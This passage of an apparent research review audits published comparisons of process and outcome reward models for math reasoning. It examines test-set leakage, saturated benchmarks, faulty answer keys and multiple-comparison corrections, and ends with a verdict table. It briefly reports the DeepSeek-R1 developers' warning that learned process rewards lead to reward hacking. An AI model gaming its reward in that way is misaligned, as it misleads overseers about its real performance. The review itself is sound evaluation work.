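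This kind of leakage favors the process reward model when the outcome-only baseline was not trained on the same problems. Majority voting uses no trained reward model, so it gains nothing from the leak. An outcome reward model trained on the same 12,000 problems might gain as much or more, because its labels directly mark which final answers are right.

The leak can also affect other datasets. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) introduces Epic50k, a set of automatic step labels. Its 3,500 problems come from the same 12,000 problems, so about 1,300 of them are MATH test problems if the selection favored neither the training set nor the test set. A model trained on Epic50k has therefore seen problems from the full MATH test set, though none from MATH500, even if it never used PRM800K.

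Papers should name the exact test set they checked for overlap. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports using about 265,000 samples from PRM800K "after deduplication against the test set". Removing the MATH500 problems would change almost nothing, since PRM800K's training set already excludes them, but removing all 5,000 MATH test problems would take out more than a third of the training problems. Even with any remaining leak, the resulting model scored 86.9% on MATH in best-of-8, slightly below the 87.1% for majority voting.

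Each side of a comparison needs its own check for leaked test items. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests on MATH500, which is separate by construction from the PRM800K data it uses for process labels. Its outcome-labeled data comes from AceMath, and the paper relies on the AceMath developers' filtering. Filtering is a weaker safeguard because it can miss reworded problems.

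### Benchmarks built from the same problems

Leaving out the MATH test set doesn't prevent leakage if another benchmark reuses its problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Its MATH subset has 1,000 solutions. If the problems came evenly from the full test set, about 900 of them answer problems that are also in PRM800K. Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems before training their own model on PRM800K, and anyone else who tests a model trained on PRM800K on ProcessBench should do the same.

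The other subsets help show whether a leak explains a result. In the Qwen team's comparison of label sources, the model trained on PRM800K beat the one trained on the team's automatic labels by 15.3 F1 points on the MATH subset, 31.3 on OlympiadBench and 24.5 on Omni-MATH, but trailed it by 5.8 on GSM8K. If familiarity with MATH problems were the main reason for its success, its lead should have been largest on the MATH subset.

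*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) took fully correct solutions from both the training and test portions of PRM800K and used GPT-4o to insert errors into most of them. A model trained on PRM800K may therefore have seen the original solution with every step labeled as correct. This could help the model if the altered step stands out, or hurt it if the familiar solution leads it to mark that step correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by excluding every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison.

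Exposure alone does not seem to guarantee a high score. In Song and colleagues' results, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma-PRM800k scored 52.0, two other Llemma reward models scored 50.5 and 50.3, and the best process reward model scored 68.2. Excluding exposed models is still sensible when the differences of interest are only a point or two.

### Leakage into the generator

When the generator has seen the test problems, every method that selects among its solutions can benefit. Lightman and colleagues thought some MATH problems had probably entered their models' pretraining data, since people discuss them online. They removed the matches they could find from their mathematical training text, but warned that reworded copies are hard to detect. They expected any contamination to affect all methods similarly and leave the comparison between them mostly intact.

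That is a reasonable expectation for two reward models that start from the same backbone and score the same solutions, but the effect on the measured lead depends on how well the generator has memorised a problem. Strong contamination of the generator can hide a real advantage. If the generator has memorised the solution, nearly all its samples are right, so every method succeeds and the problem is no longer discordant. If this happens on a quarter of the problems, a six-point lead on the others shrinks to 4.5 points overall.

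Weak memorization can have the opposite effect. If exposure raises the share of correct samples on a hard problem from 0.1% to 10%, the chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct rises from 6% to almost 100%. Majority voting will still fail if one wrong answer is more common, but a good reward model can now select a correct solution. In this case, contamination of the generator increases the lead of both reward models over majority voting.

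Lightman and colleagues point out that their process reward model regularly found correct solutions to problems the generator solved only a few percent of the time. They take this low success rate as a sign that the generator had not seen those problems. The low rate is good evidence against full memorisation, but slight exposure to the problems could also produce it.

### Wrong answers and saturated benchmarks

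A benchmark is saturated when systems solve nearly all of its problems, and GSM8K is close to this point. In best-of-8 results from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, majority voting scores 96.7%, and process reward models trained on four kinds of labels score 96.9% or 97.0%. A perfect selector would score 98.1%. A reward model could therefore gain at most about 18 of the 1,319 problems over majority voting, and the largest gain in that comparison is about four.

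Because the systems differ on so few problems, a handful of errors in the answer key can change the result. Suppose a process reward model solves ten problems that majority voting misses, and majority voting solves two that the process reward model misses. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.039. If we add five problems with wrong keys, less than 0.4% of the GSM8K test set, on which the process reward model picks the true answer and majority voting picks the same wrong answer as the key, the count becomes ten to seven and the p-value rises to 0.63.

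Faulty problems are also likely to be concentrated among the ones that strong systems fail, since a correct solution to a faulty problem counts as a failure. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues, covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audited problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest. But even a system that wrote correct solutions to all 500 issues could score as low as 84%.

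The m-out-of-N bootstrap removed most of the winner's curse on this benchmark, but it estimated how often systems would pass more tests of the same kind, with the same flaws. Resampling the existing problems cannot show that the tests are wrong.

Step labels can be faulty too. Volunteers who checked 10% of PRMBench for Song and colleagues judged more than 92% of the modifications correct. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 of the 6,216 items may be flawed. Three of the leading process reward models score 65.1, 65.3 and 65.5, so the flawed items could easily determine how they rank.

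ProcessBench uses a stricter labelling procedure. Three experts label each solution, and up to two more join if they disagree. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed. Discarding these solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the solutions that are hardest to judge, on which process reward models might have differed most in accuracy.

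### New test sets for old benchmarks

The best way to find out how much reuse has degraded a benchmark is to build another one like it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labeling images as closely as they could, producing 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

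A drop like this can have three causes. Developers may have adapted their models to the old images, the new images may be systematically harder, or the new sample may be unlucky. Random sampling could explain only about one point of the drop. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models. Developers had the most opportunity to adapt the newest and most accurate models to the old test sets, so overfitting should have made those models lose the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the models regained almost all of their original accuracy.

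The absolute scores changed a lot, but the ranking hardly moved. This is reassuring for comparing process and outcome reward models, where the question is which system is better. However, the models in the study ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original ImageNet test, and close competitors did change places. The top model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, though only 0.4 points had separated them on the original test. Many gains from process reward models are not much larger than that.

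#### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by studying 120 Kaggle competitions, where the organisers usually split the test examples at random into public and private parts. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores determine the winner. If repeated submissions cause overfitting, public scores should end up higher than private ones.

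Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting in most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. The average difference between public and private scores was usually within two points and equally likely to go either way. Five competitions had larger differences, but four of these had very small test sets or data from very few people, and the fifth did not split its examples randomly. The top 10% of submissions showed more signs of overfitting than submissions in general, but the effect was typically below one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

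#### Similar models make similar mistakes

These studies found much less damage from repeated testing than theory allows. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), is that researchers keep testing models that behave alike. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent mistakes.

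When two models get nearly the same items right, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy will probably overstate the other's by a similar amount, so the second model adds little chance of a new, larger error. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the ordinary calculation allows researchers to test about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, with at most a 5% risk that any measured accuracy is off by more than one percentage point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also prove that similarity can reduce the error when researchers choose later models in response to earlier scores, but only if the models that might be tested are similar enough.

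Variants of a reward model that choose among the same candidate solutions are probably also very similar, so the same explanation may apply to them. Similarity doesn't help with leaked problems, because twenty variants trained on PRM800K would all benefit from the same 4,500 test problems, and their agreement would make the inflated result look more reliable.

#### Why reward models may be different

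These studies show that heavy reuse need not ruin a benchmark, but there are several reasons to be careful about applying them to reward models:

- MATH500 has a twentieth of the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest, and a year's two AIME exams have only 30 problems between them.
- Kaggle hides the test labels. The MATH500 problems and answers are public, and language models train on web text that may include them.
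- A best-of-N result depends on both a generator and a reward model. Either can have seen the test problems, and a new generator can change the ranking of the reward models.

### Fresh problems for language models

Results were more mixed on GSM1k, a set of grade-school problems that Scale AI had people write in 2024 to resemble GSM8K. Several families of language models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Because the drops were uneven, fresh problems could change models' rankings as well as their scores. The study tested models that answer the problems themselves, so its findings apply more to generators than to reward models.

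In the most relevant test of reward models, Lightman and colleagues used 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, all released after they had compiled the pretraining data. When each method chose among 100 solutions, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The process reward model led the outcome reward model by 9.1 points, compared with 5.8 on MATH500.

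The lead changed by 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.6 to 9.2 if 15% of the items were discordant on both sets. The result is therefore good evidence that the lead did not depend on leaked problems, but it doesn't show that the lead grew. The two tests also differ in subject and in the number of solutions per problem. On the competition mathematics exams, which are closest to MATH, the lead was 4.1 points. On the other three exams, majority voting beat the outcome reward model, so it was the harder baseline.

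More recent papers often use the AIME, an annual American mathematics competition, as a source of fresh problems. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) trains on MATH and on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, then tests six process reward models on MATH500 and AIME 2024. With 64 solutions per problem, its own model leads MathShepherd-7B by 81.6% to 77.8% on MATH500, but the two tie at 26.7% on AIME 2024. All six models solve between four and eight of the 30 AIME problems, far too few to detect a difference of four points, so the tie does not show that the lead disappeared. The AIME 2024 problems also may not have been new to the model that generated the solutions, because it belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba released months after the 2024 exams.

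*ScalePRM* (2025) uses step rewards for reinforcement learning and includes the AIME 2025 exams in its tests. In one set of results, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, training with a process reward model raised accuracy from 9.6% to 18.1% on AIME 2024 and from 6.7% to 12.9% on AIME 2025. With a version of the reward model that reasons in words before judging, accuracy reached 26.7% and 22.7%. The gains on the newer problems were smaller by about 2 points and 1 point, differences well within the uncertainty for sets of 30 problems. These figures compare the generator before and after training, so they show that the improvement carried over to the newer problems but not that step rewards beat final-answer rewards.

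### How to check a published lead

A researcher who doubts that a benchmark still measures performance on new problems can check a reported lead as follows:

1. List the training data for the generator, both reward models and their backbones, and trace each dataset to its original problems. A search for "PRM800K" alone would miss Epic50k.
2. Search for test problems in that data. Remove formatting first, look for long shared sequences of words, and read the closest matches to catch rewording. Finding no match lowers the probability of a leak but doesn't rule it out.
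3. Remove the overlapping problems for both systems and recalculate the paired difference. For a model trained on PRM800K, this means using MATH500 instead of the full test set.
4. Check the answer key on every discordant problem, without knowing which system won. Include problems that both systems failed with different answers, because one of those answers may be right. Then correct the key and rescore both systems.
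5. Freeze both systems and test them on problems published after all their training data. Keep the generator, the number of solutions and the scoring rule unchanged, and match the difficulty of the old problems as closely as possible.
6. Calculate the lead on the old problems, D_old, and on the new ones, D_new. The standard error of the change, D_old − D_new, is √(SE_old² + SE_new²), where each SE is the paired standard error on that set.

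The last step matters because a fall in both scores doesn't by itself show whether the lead has changed. If a process reward model falls from 80% to 70% and an outcome reward model from 74% to 64%, the lead is still six points and the new problems are probably just harder. If the outcome reward model instead falls only to 69%, the lead shrinks to one point, which suggests that most of the original lead depended on the old problems.

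With 500 problems in each set and 15% of them discordant, that five-point change is about two standard errors. The change would have to be about seven points to have an 80% chance of being detected, and the same chance of detecting a three-point change would take about 2,600 problems in each set. With fewer fresh problems than that, it is more useful to report the lead on the new problems and its confidence interval than to judge whether the old benchmark had leaked.

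## Which published gains hold up

The main papers comparing process and outcome supervision include few of the safeguards described so far. Lightman and colleagues, Palandye and colleagues, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* report no paired test of the difference between their process and outcome results. None of the comparisons audited below is corrected for every variant and benchmark its researchers tried. But the published accuracies and problem counts are often enough to work out whether a gain would survive such a correction.

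The same five questions apply to each comparison:

- Did the two sides differ only in their supervision?
- How many variants could the researchers have reported on each side?
- Does the stated uncertainty cover the choice of problems, the training runs, both or neither?
- Could either side have trained on the test problems?
- Has another experiment found the same gain?

Each result gets one of three verdicts. A gain "survives a stated correction" if it stays significant after correcting for a given number of comparisons, even assuming the two systems' errors are independent. It "depends on unpublished information" if a missing quantity, such as the variation between training runs, could change whether it is significant. It is "not supported" if the published figures show no clear gain or rule out significance.

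### Similar accuracy on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues made an early direct comparison on GSM8K and found similar final-answer error rates for process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues say process supervision reached similar error rates with less data, while Palandye and colleagues describe outcome supervision as label-efficient. Both can be right, because a process-supervised model may need fewer solutions but needs a label for every step. Palandye and colleagues also say process supervision led to substantially fewer reasoning errors in the Uesato study.

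With 1,319 test problems, the experiment could have missed a difference of one or two percentage points, but its result is evidence against a large advantage in final-answer accuracy on easy problems.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' findings to the amount of supervision. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision pulled ahead when both had plenty of data. This would reconcile the two studies, but they also used different base models and benchmarks, and these results don't show which difference mattered most.

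### The 5.8-point gap on MATH500

The two reward models behind the 78.2% and 72.4% differed in their training solutions as well as their labels. The process reward model trained on 75,000 solutions, most of which Lightman and colleagues had picked because they looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. The outcome reward model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large with no overlap. They chose this separate set to make the baseline strong, because they expected an outcome reward model trained only on the process model's solutions to do poorly when so few of them reached the right answer. They also tried mixing random solutions into the process model's set, which didn't help.

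The gap is therefore between two complete recipes, and some of it may come from how the solutions were chosen. In a smaller experiment, picking convincing wrong answers made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient as picking solutions at random. That estimate comes from the slopes of two fitted lines and has no confidence interval. The model trained on the largest set of solutions chosen this way also fell slightly below the line fitted for that method.

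The process reward model also had many chances to improve. Its developers collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained it between rounds. Choosing the best of four scoring rules on the 500 test problems added at most four problems to its lead. The paper does not give the total number of versions tested on those problems.

#### The matched experiment

Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment to isolate the effect of the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large process reward model to label solutions for smaller models, which had about 200 times less pretraining. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three kinds of reward model on exactly the same solutions:

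- The process reward models received a label for each step up to the first wrong one. A step counted as wrong if the large model gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.
- One set of outcome reward models received a single label per solution, which was positive only if the large model accepted every step.
- The other set received a single label based on the final answer.

When each model chose among 500 solutions, the process reward models outperformed the outcome reward models at every training set size. Outcome labels based on all the steps also worked better than those based on final answers.

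This ordering separates two benefits of judging steps. First, solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning no longer count as good examples. Second, the reward model learns where the first mistake occurred. Only the second benefit requires a model that scores individual steps. Lightman and colleagues consider the cleaner outcome labels the more relevant baseline because they think MATH may exaggerate the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning. The final-answer baseline is more useful to a team deciding whether to pay for step labels, since the cleaner labels already require someone to judge the steps.

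The published graphs show the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. Suppose all three process models beat all three outcome models at one training-set size. A permutation test, which counts how often a random relabeling of the six models would separate them as cleanly, gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. The same separation at a second size, with new training runs, would lower it to 0.005. Winning at every size is therefore good evidence that the gain isn't due to luck in training. The error bars don't include luck in the choice of test problems. The labels also contain the large model's mistakes, so the gain from human labels could be larger or smaller.

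#### The recent exams

Lightman and colleagues found a 9.1-point lead on recent exams, which checks the gain on new problems. The paper's text lists 224 questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234. Some percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of questions. For example, 53.2% of the 84 competition questions would be 44.7. The figures may be averages over several sets of solutions, but the paper doesn't explain them.

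Neither problem changes the conclusion much. If the two models' errors were independent, z would be 2.13 with 234 questions, 2.08 with 224, and 2.13 on MATH500. The two sets compare the same pair of models on different problems, so we can add their z values and divide by √2, which gives 3.0 and a p-value of 0.0026. The combined lead would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for about 19 comparisons, or for many more if the errors overlap as much as they usually do for models choosing among the same solutions.

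This is strong evidence that one particular process reward model was better than one particular outcome reward model. Because the comparison used only one large model of each type, it does not show how reliably the same training recipe would produce that advantage again.

The results by difficulty suggest one reason for the gap. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model became slightly less accurate as it chose among more solutions, while the process reward model did not. The outcome model lost accuracy because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could mistakenly rank first.

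### Open models against majority voting

Most developers can't use the reward models from that study, so *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* provides a more practical test. It compares open process reward models with majority voting over eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, averages 66.2% over seven benchmarks. Nine process reward models, including two that the Qwen team trained on existing datasets for comparison, all score lower, with averages between 61.6% and 64.9%.

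The Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter model averages 67.6% and beats majority voting on all seven benchmarks. If each benchmark counts as one observation, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.016. This would remain significant after correction for at most three attempts, but the paper describes more than a dozen trained versions that the team scored in best-of-8. The sign test ignores the size of each lead, so per-problem results could give stronger or weaker evidence.

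The advantage also depends on the setup. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the released model scores 69.9%, slightly below majority voting at 70.2%. With 64 solutions per problem from the smaller generator, it scores 56.1% and majority voting scores 56.3%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model, matched the released model's best-of-8 score of 67.6% when the researchers asked it to compare solutions two at a time.

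The 72-billion-parameter process and outcome reward models are nearly tied on average. With eight solutions from the smaller generator, the process model scores higher on three benchmarks and the outcome model on four. But on MATH500 with 64 solutions, the process model leads by 87.8% to 82.0%. That is 29 problems, the same margin as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, so a paper that reported only this result would look like a successful replication.

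This gain is one of at least 20 comparisons between the process model and the outcome model. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the problems, the exact p-value is about 0.001, which passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. If the models' errors are independent, the p-value is about 0.01, which does not pass. On the other five benchmarks with 64 solutions per problem, the process model scores higher on two and the outcome model on three.

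The outcome model's 82.0% on MATH500 is also below majority voting's 84.2%. The outcome model in the earlier study declined on the easiest problems. Together, these results suggest that outcome reward models may be more likely to pick wrong solutions when they choose among many solutions to problems the generator usually solves. This hypothesis comes from existing results, so it needs to be tested on new ones. The two 72-billion-parameter models also come from separate projects with different training data, so comparing them can't show what step labels add.

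### Beyond mathematics

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of reward model in mathematics and then across 14 subjects, including law, biology and economics. Two are discriminative, meaning they output a score directly. The outcome model scores the whole solution, while the process model scores each step and uses the lowest score. The other two are generative, meaning they write a check of the solution before giving a verdict. Their score is the probability of a positive verdict, averaged over several checks. The generative process model judges the steps in order and stops at the first error.

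In mathematics, all four models were trained on PRM800K from the same backbones. The discriminative process model beat the discriminative outcome model at choosing among 16 solutions per problem on GSM8K and MATH. With the smaller backbone, the outcome model did worse than majority voting. These results are averages over three runs and agree with those of Lightman and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues trained their outcome models in two unusual ways, though. They used only PRM800K solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had avoided because so few of them are correct, and this probably hurt the models. They also labeled a solution as correct only if every step was correct, so the models used step labels indirectly, which may have helped them.

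For the 14 subjects, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, with 5,750 training questions and 2,063 test questions. One language model wrote the solutions and a larger one labeled the steps. The discriminative process and outcome models now did about equally well. The generative process model was not competitive, and the generative outcome model was the most robust overall. Results were similar for solutions from four other generators.

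Lee and colleagues call these gains significant but report no significance test, and each MMLU-Pro result comes from a single run. Comparing all six pairs of reward models in each of 14 subjects with each of five generators would take 420 tests. If exactly one of the two models being compared leads to a correct answer on 15% of questions, a test within one subject could reliably detect only a difference of about nine percentage points or more, and a test on all 2,063 questions a difference of about 2.4 points or more. Either discriminative model could therefore have a small advantage despite their tie.

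The generative models were also less well matched. A larger language model wrote their training checks, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with the labels. The outcome model's checks had to agree only on the final verdict, while the process model's had to agree on every step up to the first error. This left 171,780 examples for the outcome model and 94,156 for the process model.

#### Why step scores might fail on long solutions

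Lee and colleagues argue that errors in step scores add up. Suppose the true score of a solution is the product of T step probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in the log score is the sum of T step errors. If each step error has a variance of at least σ² and negative correlations remove at most 2γT from the total, then

E[error²] ≥ (σ² − 2γ)T

If step errors are independent and σ is 0.1, the typical error is at least 0.2 for a four-step solution and 0.4 for a 16-step solution. The upper bound on an outcome reward model's typical error does not depend on the number of steps.

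However, the proof assumes that the variance of the outcome model's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length. It also multiplies the step scores, while the experiments used the lowest step score. Best-of-N depends only on how the solutions to one problem rank against each other, so an error that shifts all their scores equally doesn't change which solution is chosen.

The experimental evidence for this explanation is mixed. Both process models became considerably worse than the outcome models at judging final answers as solutions got longer. But across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative process model and only −0.06 for the discriminative one. With 14 subjects, the first correlation has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for the four models tested.

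The way the training data was filtered may explain more of the generative process model's difficulty. Filtering removed many checks of long solutions, because these were more likely to disagree with at least one label. The model therefore trained mostly on shorter solutions than those it had to judge. Noisy labels are another possible cause. When Lee and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative process model's performance dropped sharply. Labels written by a language model for law or medicine probably contain more mistakes than human labels for mathematics.

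#### The same solutions counted in opposite ways

Part of the disagreement is about solutions that contain a mistake but reach the right answer. ProcessBench has 521 of these among its 3,400 solutions (15.3%). *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* gives a reward model credit for finding the mistake. Lee and colleagues count these solutions as correct because the final answer is right, so a process reward model that reports the mistake loses credit.

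Their approach suits a system that only has to submit an answer, especially if a later step corrected the mistake, while the Qwen team's is better when someone will rely on the reasoning. Neither paper reports how many of the 521 solutions corrected themselves and how many were lucky.

#### Data-analysis agents

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested reward models on agents that write and run code to answer questions about data files. Existing process reward models tended to miss mistakes that produced a wrong result without an error message. They also tended to penalise too heavily the mistakes that agents often make and then correct after reading the error message, such as guessing a wrong column name. The researchers therefore built DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter process reward model that can run code to check a step and gives half marks for a correctable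 mistake.

With 16 attempts per task to choose from, DataPRM solved 20 of 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench and majority voting solved 18, a lead too small to be statistically significant. On a second benchmark, DABStep, the published percentages correspond to 184 of 450 tasks for DataPRM and 171 for majority voting. This 13-task lead is significant in a single test only if no more than 37 tasks were solved by one method and not the other.

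The paper also includes a stronger baseline, in which the language model that made the attempts scores its own work. DataPRM beats it by one task on ScienceAgentBench and five on DABStep. Neither lead is large enough to be statistically significant, no matter how many of the same tasks both methods solved. Qiu and colleagues also report DABStep scores for seven other versions of DataPRM, and the published version scores highest with 16 attempts. The simplest version, which can't run code and gives no half marks, solved 175 tasks, four more than majority voting.

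The paper provides better evidence that process reward models may not transfer to a new kind of task. With 16 attempts, all six earlier process reward models scored below majority voting on DABStep. For the three smallest, with 7 billion parameters each, the deficit is significant even if we assume independent errors and correct for all 18 comparisons (six models at three numbers of attempts).

### Reinforcement learning

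The largest gap in this audit comes from Palandye and colleagues, who found that step rewards beat final-answer rewards by ten points on GSM8K, or about 132 of the 1,319 problems. Even if the two methods' errors were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 points and z would be 5.2, so luck in the choice of problems could not explain the lead, even after a correction for thousands of comparisons.

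But each accuracy comes from a single training run, and the researchers call the gap indicative. If a model's accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of s points, the standard error of the gap is √(1.9² + 2s²). The gap would no longer be significant if s were above 3.3 points, or above 2.1 points after correcting for the ten possible comparisons among the five trained models.

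Three models trained on mixed rewards give a rough idea of how large s might be.

| Weight on step rewards | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |

Palandye and colleagues suggest that conflicting signals caused the low score at a weight of 0.1, but variation between training runs could also have caused it. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the weight on step rewards, the five results scatter around that line by about 2.4 points. The fitted line rises by 11.8 points from the lowest weight to the highest, with a p-value of about 0.02. The trend is some evidence for a real gain, but that evidence depends on assuming a straight line after seeing the results. Repeating the two main runs a few times would be a much better test.

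The step rewards also came from reference solutions instead of a process reward model, so a fairer baseline would use those solutions too, for example by training the model to reproduce them.

Higher accuracy did not bring better reasoning in this study. The paper's table contradicts the abstract's claim that process rewards lead to more valid steps. On 45 problems, the reasoning was valid in about 10 solutions after training with step rewards alone, 18 after training with final-answer rewards and 25 before any training. Solutions also became longer, averaging 6.5 more steps than the reference with step rewards and 3.6 more with final-answer rewards. The mixture with 90% step rewards did much better, with about 27 valid solutions and an accuracy of 61.10%.

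Qiu and colleagues also used a mixture when they trained an agent with DataPRM. Half the reward came from the outcome and half from the average step score. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the outcome, they replaced that score with the outcome. The outcome therefore determined 60% of the reward for a five-step attempt. They report that the mixture did better than outcome rewards alone, reaching 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench. This tests adding step scores to an outcome reward, so it can't show that step scores could replace the outcome reward.

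Other developers have had less success. Agrawal and colleagues found in *VeriGate* that training directly on combined step scores raised those scores but not the share of correct answers. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label steps reliably at scale, and they warned that a learned process reward leads to reward hacking. They still considered such models useful for ranking finished solutions. Their account gives no accuracies for this attempt, so outsiders can't judge how large the disadvantage was.

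### Verdicts on the main claims

The table gives a verdict on each main claim. All the corrections are calculations from published figures.

| Claim | Published result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervision improves final answers on GSM8K (Uesato and colleagues) | Similar error rates | Not supported |
| One large process model beats one large outcome model (Lightman and colleagues) | +5.8 points on MATH500, +9.1 on recent exams | Survives correction for about 19 comparisons |
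| Step labels beat outcome labels on the same solutions (Lightman and colleagues) | Ahead at every training-set size, three seeds | Depends on unpublished information: uncertainty from the choice of problems |
| A 7-billion-parameter process model beats majority voting (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*) | +1.4 points with one setup, slightly behind with two others | Depends on unpublished information: results for each problem |
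| A 72-billion-parameter process model beats an outcome model of the same size on average (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*) | +0.4, −0.1 and −1.3 points | Not supported |
| A discriminative process model beats an outcome model in mathematics (Lee and colleagues) | Ahead in three-run averages | Depends on unpublished information: a paired test and a standard outcome baseline |
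| The same advantage holds across 14 subjects (Lee and colleagues) | About equal | Not supported |
| A generative outcome model is the most robust (Lee and colleagues) | Best overall, one run | Depends on unpublished information: repeated runs and a paired test |
| DataPRM beats majority voting on DABStep (Qiu and colleagues) | +13 of 450 tasks | Depends on unpublished information: the number of discordant tasks |
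| DataPRM beats a model that scores its own work (Qiu and colleagues) | +1 of 78 tasks, +5 of 450 | Not supported |
| Step rewards beat final-answer rewards in training (Palandye and colleagues) | +10.0 points, one run each | Depends on unpublished information: variation between training runs |

### The case for a general advantage

Supporters of process supervision can point to the matched experiment, where only the labels differed and step labels gave better results at every training-set size. The large process reward model also kept its lead on unseen exams, and Lee and colleagues found an advantage in mathematics with different backbones and a different generator. Mixed results elsewhere often come from process reward models trained on automatic labels, so they may reflect poor labels more than a weakness of step scores.

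A good process reward model can also select correct solutions that majority voting would miss. Lightman and colleagues give a hand-picked example, a trigonometry problem that the generator solved only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, about two of its 1,860 solutions would be correct, and the process reward model selected a correct one.

The strongest argument for process reward models may be that their step scores can locate errors. Final-answer accuracy doesn't measure this, but a teacher or someone checking a long calculation needs to know which step is wrong. On ProcessBench, the 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored about twice as high as the outcome reward model of the same size. Of the 521 solutions with a right answer but a mistake in the reasoning, the process model found the mistake in about 342.

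A model's ability to find the mistake in a solution depends heavily on the labels it was trained on. The Qwen team trained several 7-billion-parameter models to compare labels. The one trained on human labels found the mistake in about 174 of the 521 solutions, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels found it in about 19. On the two olympiad-level subsets alone, the counts were 124 and 10, so leaked MATH problems can't explain the difference.

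Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and so gives a model less opportunity to reach a good result by unacceptable means. In their experiments process supervision also improved performance, which safer methods sometimes reduce. They note that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

### The case against a general advantage

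Critics can reply that most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where solutions divide neatly into steps that people can label reliably. Across 14 subjects with automatic labels, process reward models lost their advantage in choosing answers. Even in mathematics, many open process reward models did not beat majority voting, and in data analysis, earlier ones did clearly worse than voting.

Outcome reward models may also learn about the reasoning in a solution, even though their labels cover only the final answer. Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each solution and replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The outcome models became much less accurate, so they must have been using the earlier steps. Final-answer labels can also be used to train a model that scores steps. Most versions of ImplicitPRM, which is trained this way, matched or beat a process reward model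 trained on automatic step labels.

A process reward model may not be the best tool even for locating errors. In the same ProcessBench comparison, the general reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 when asked to judge each solution, almost ten points above the best process reward model. The 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model, which was not built for the task, beat seven of the nine smaller process reward models from other groups or existing datasets. General models cost more to run than small reward models, but they need no new step labels.

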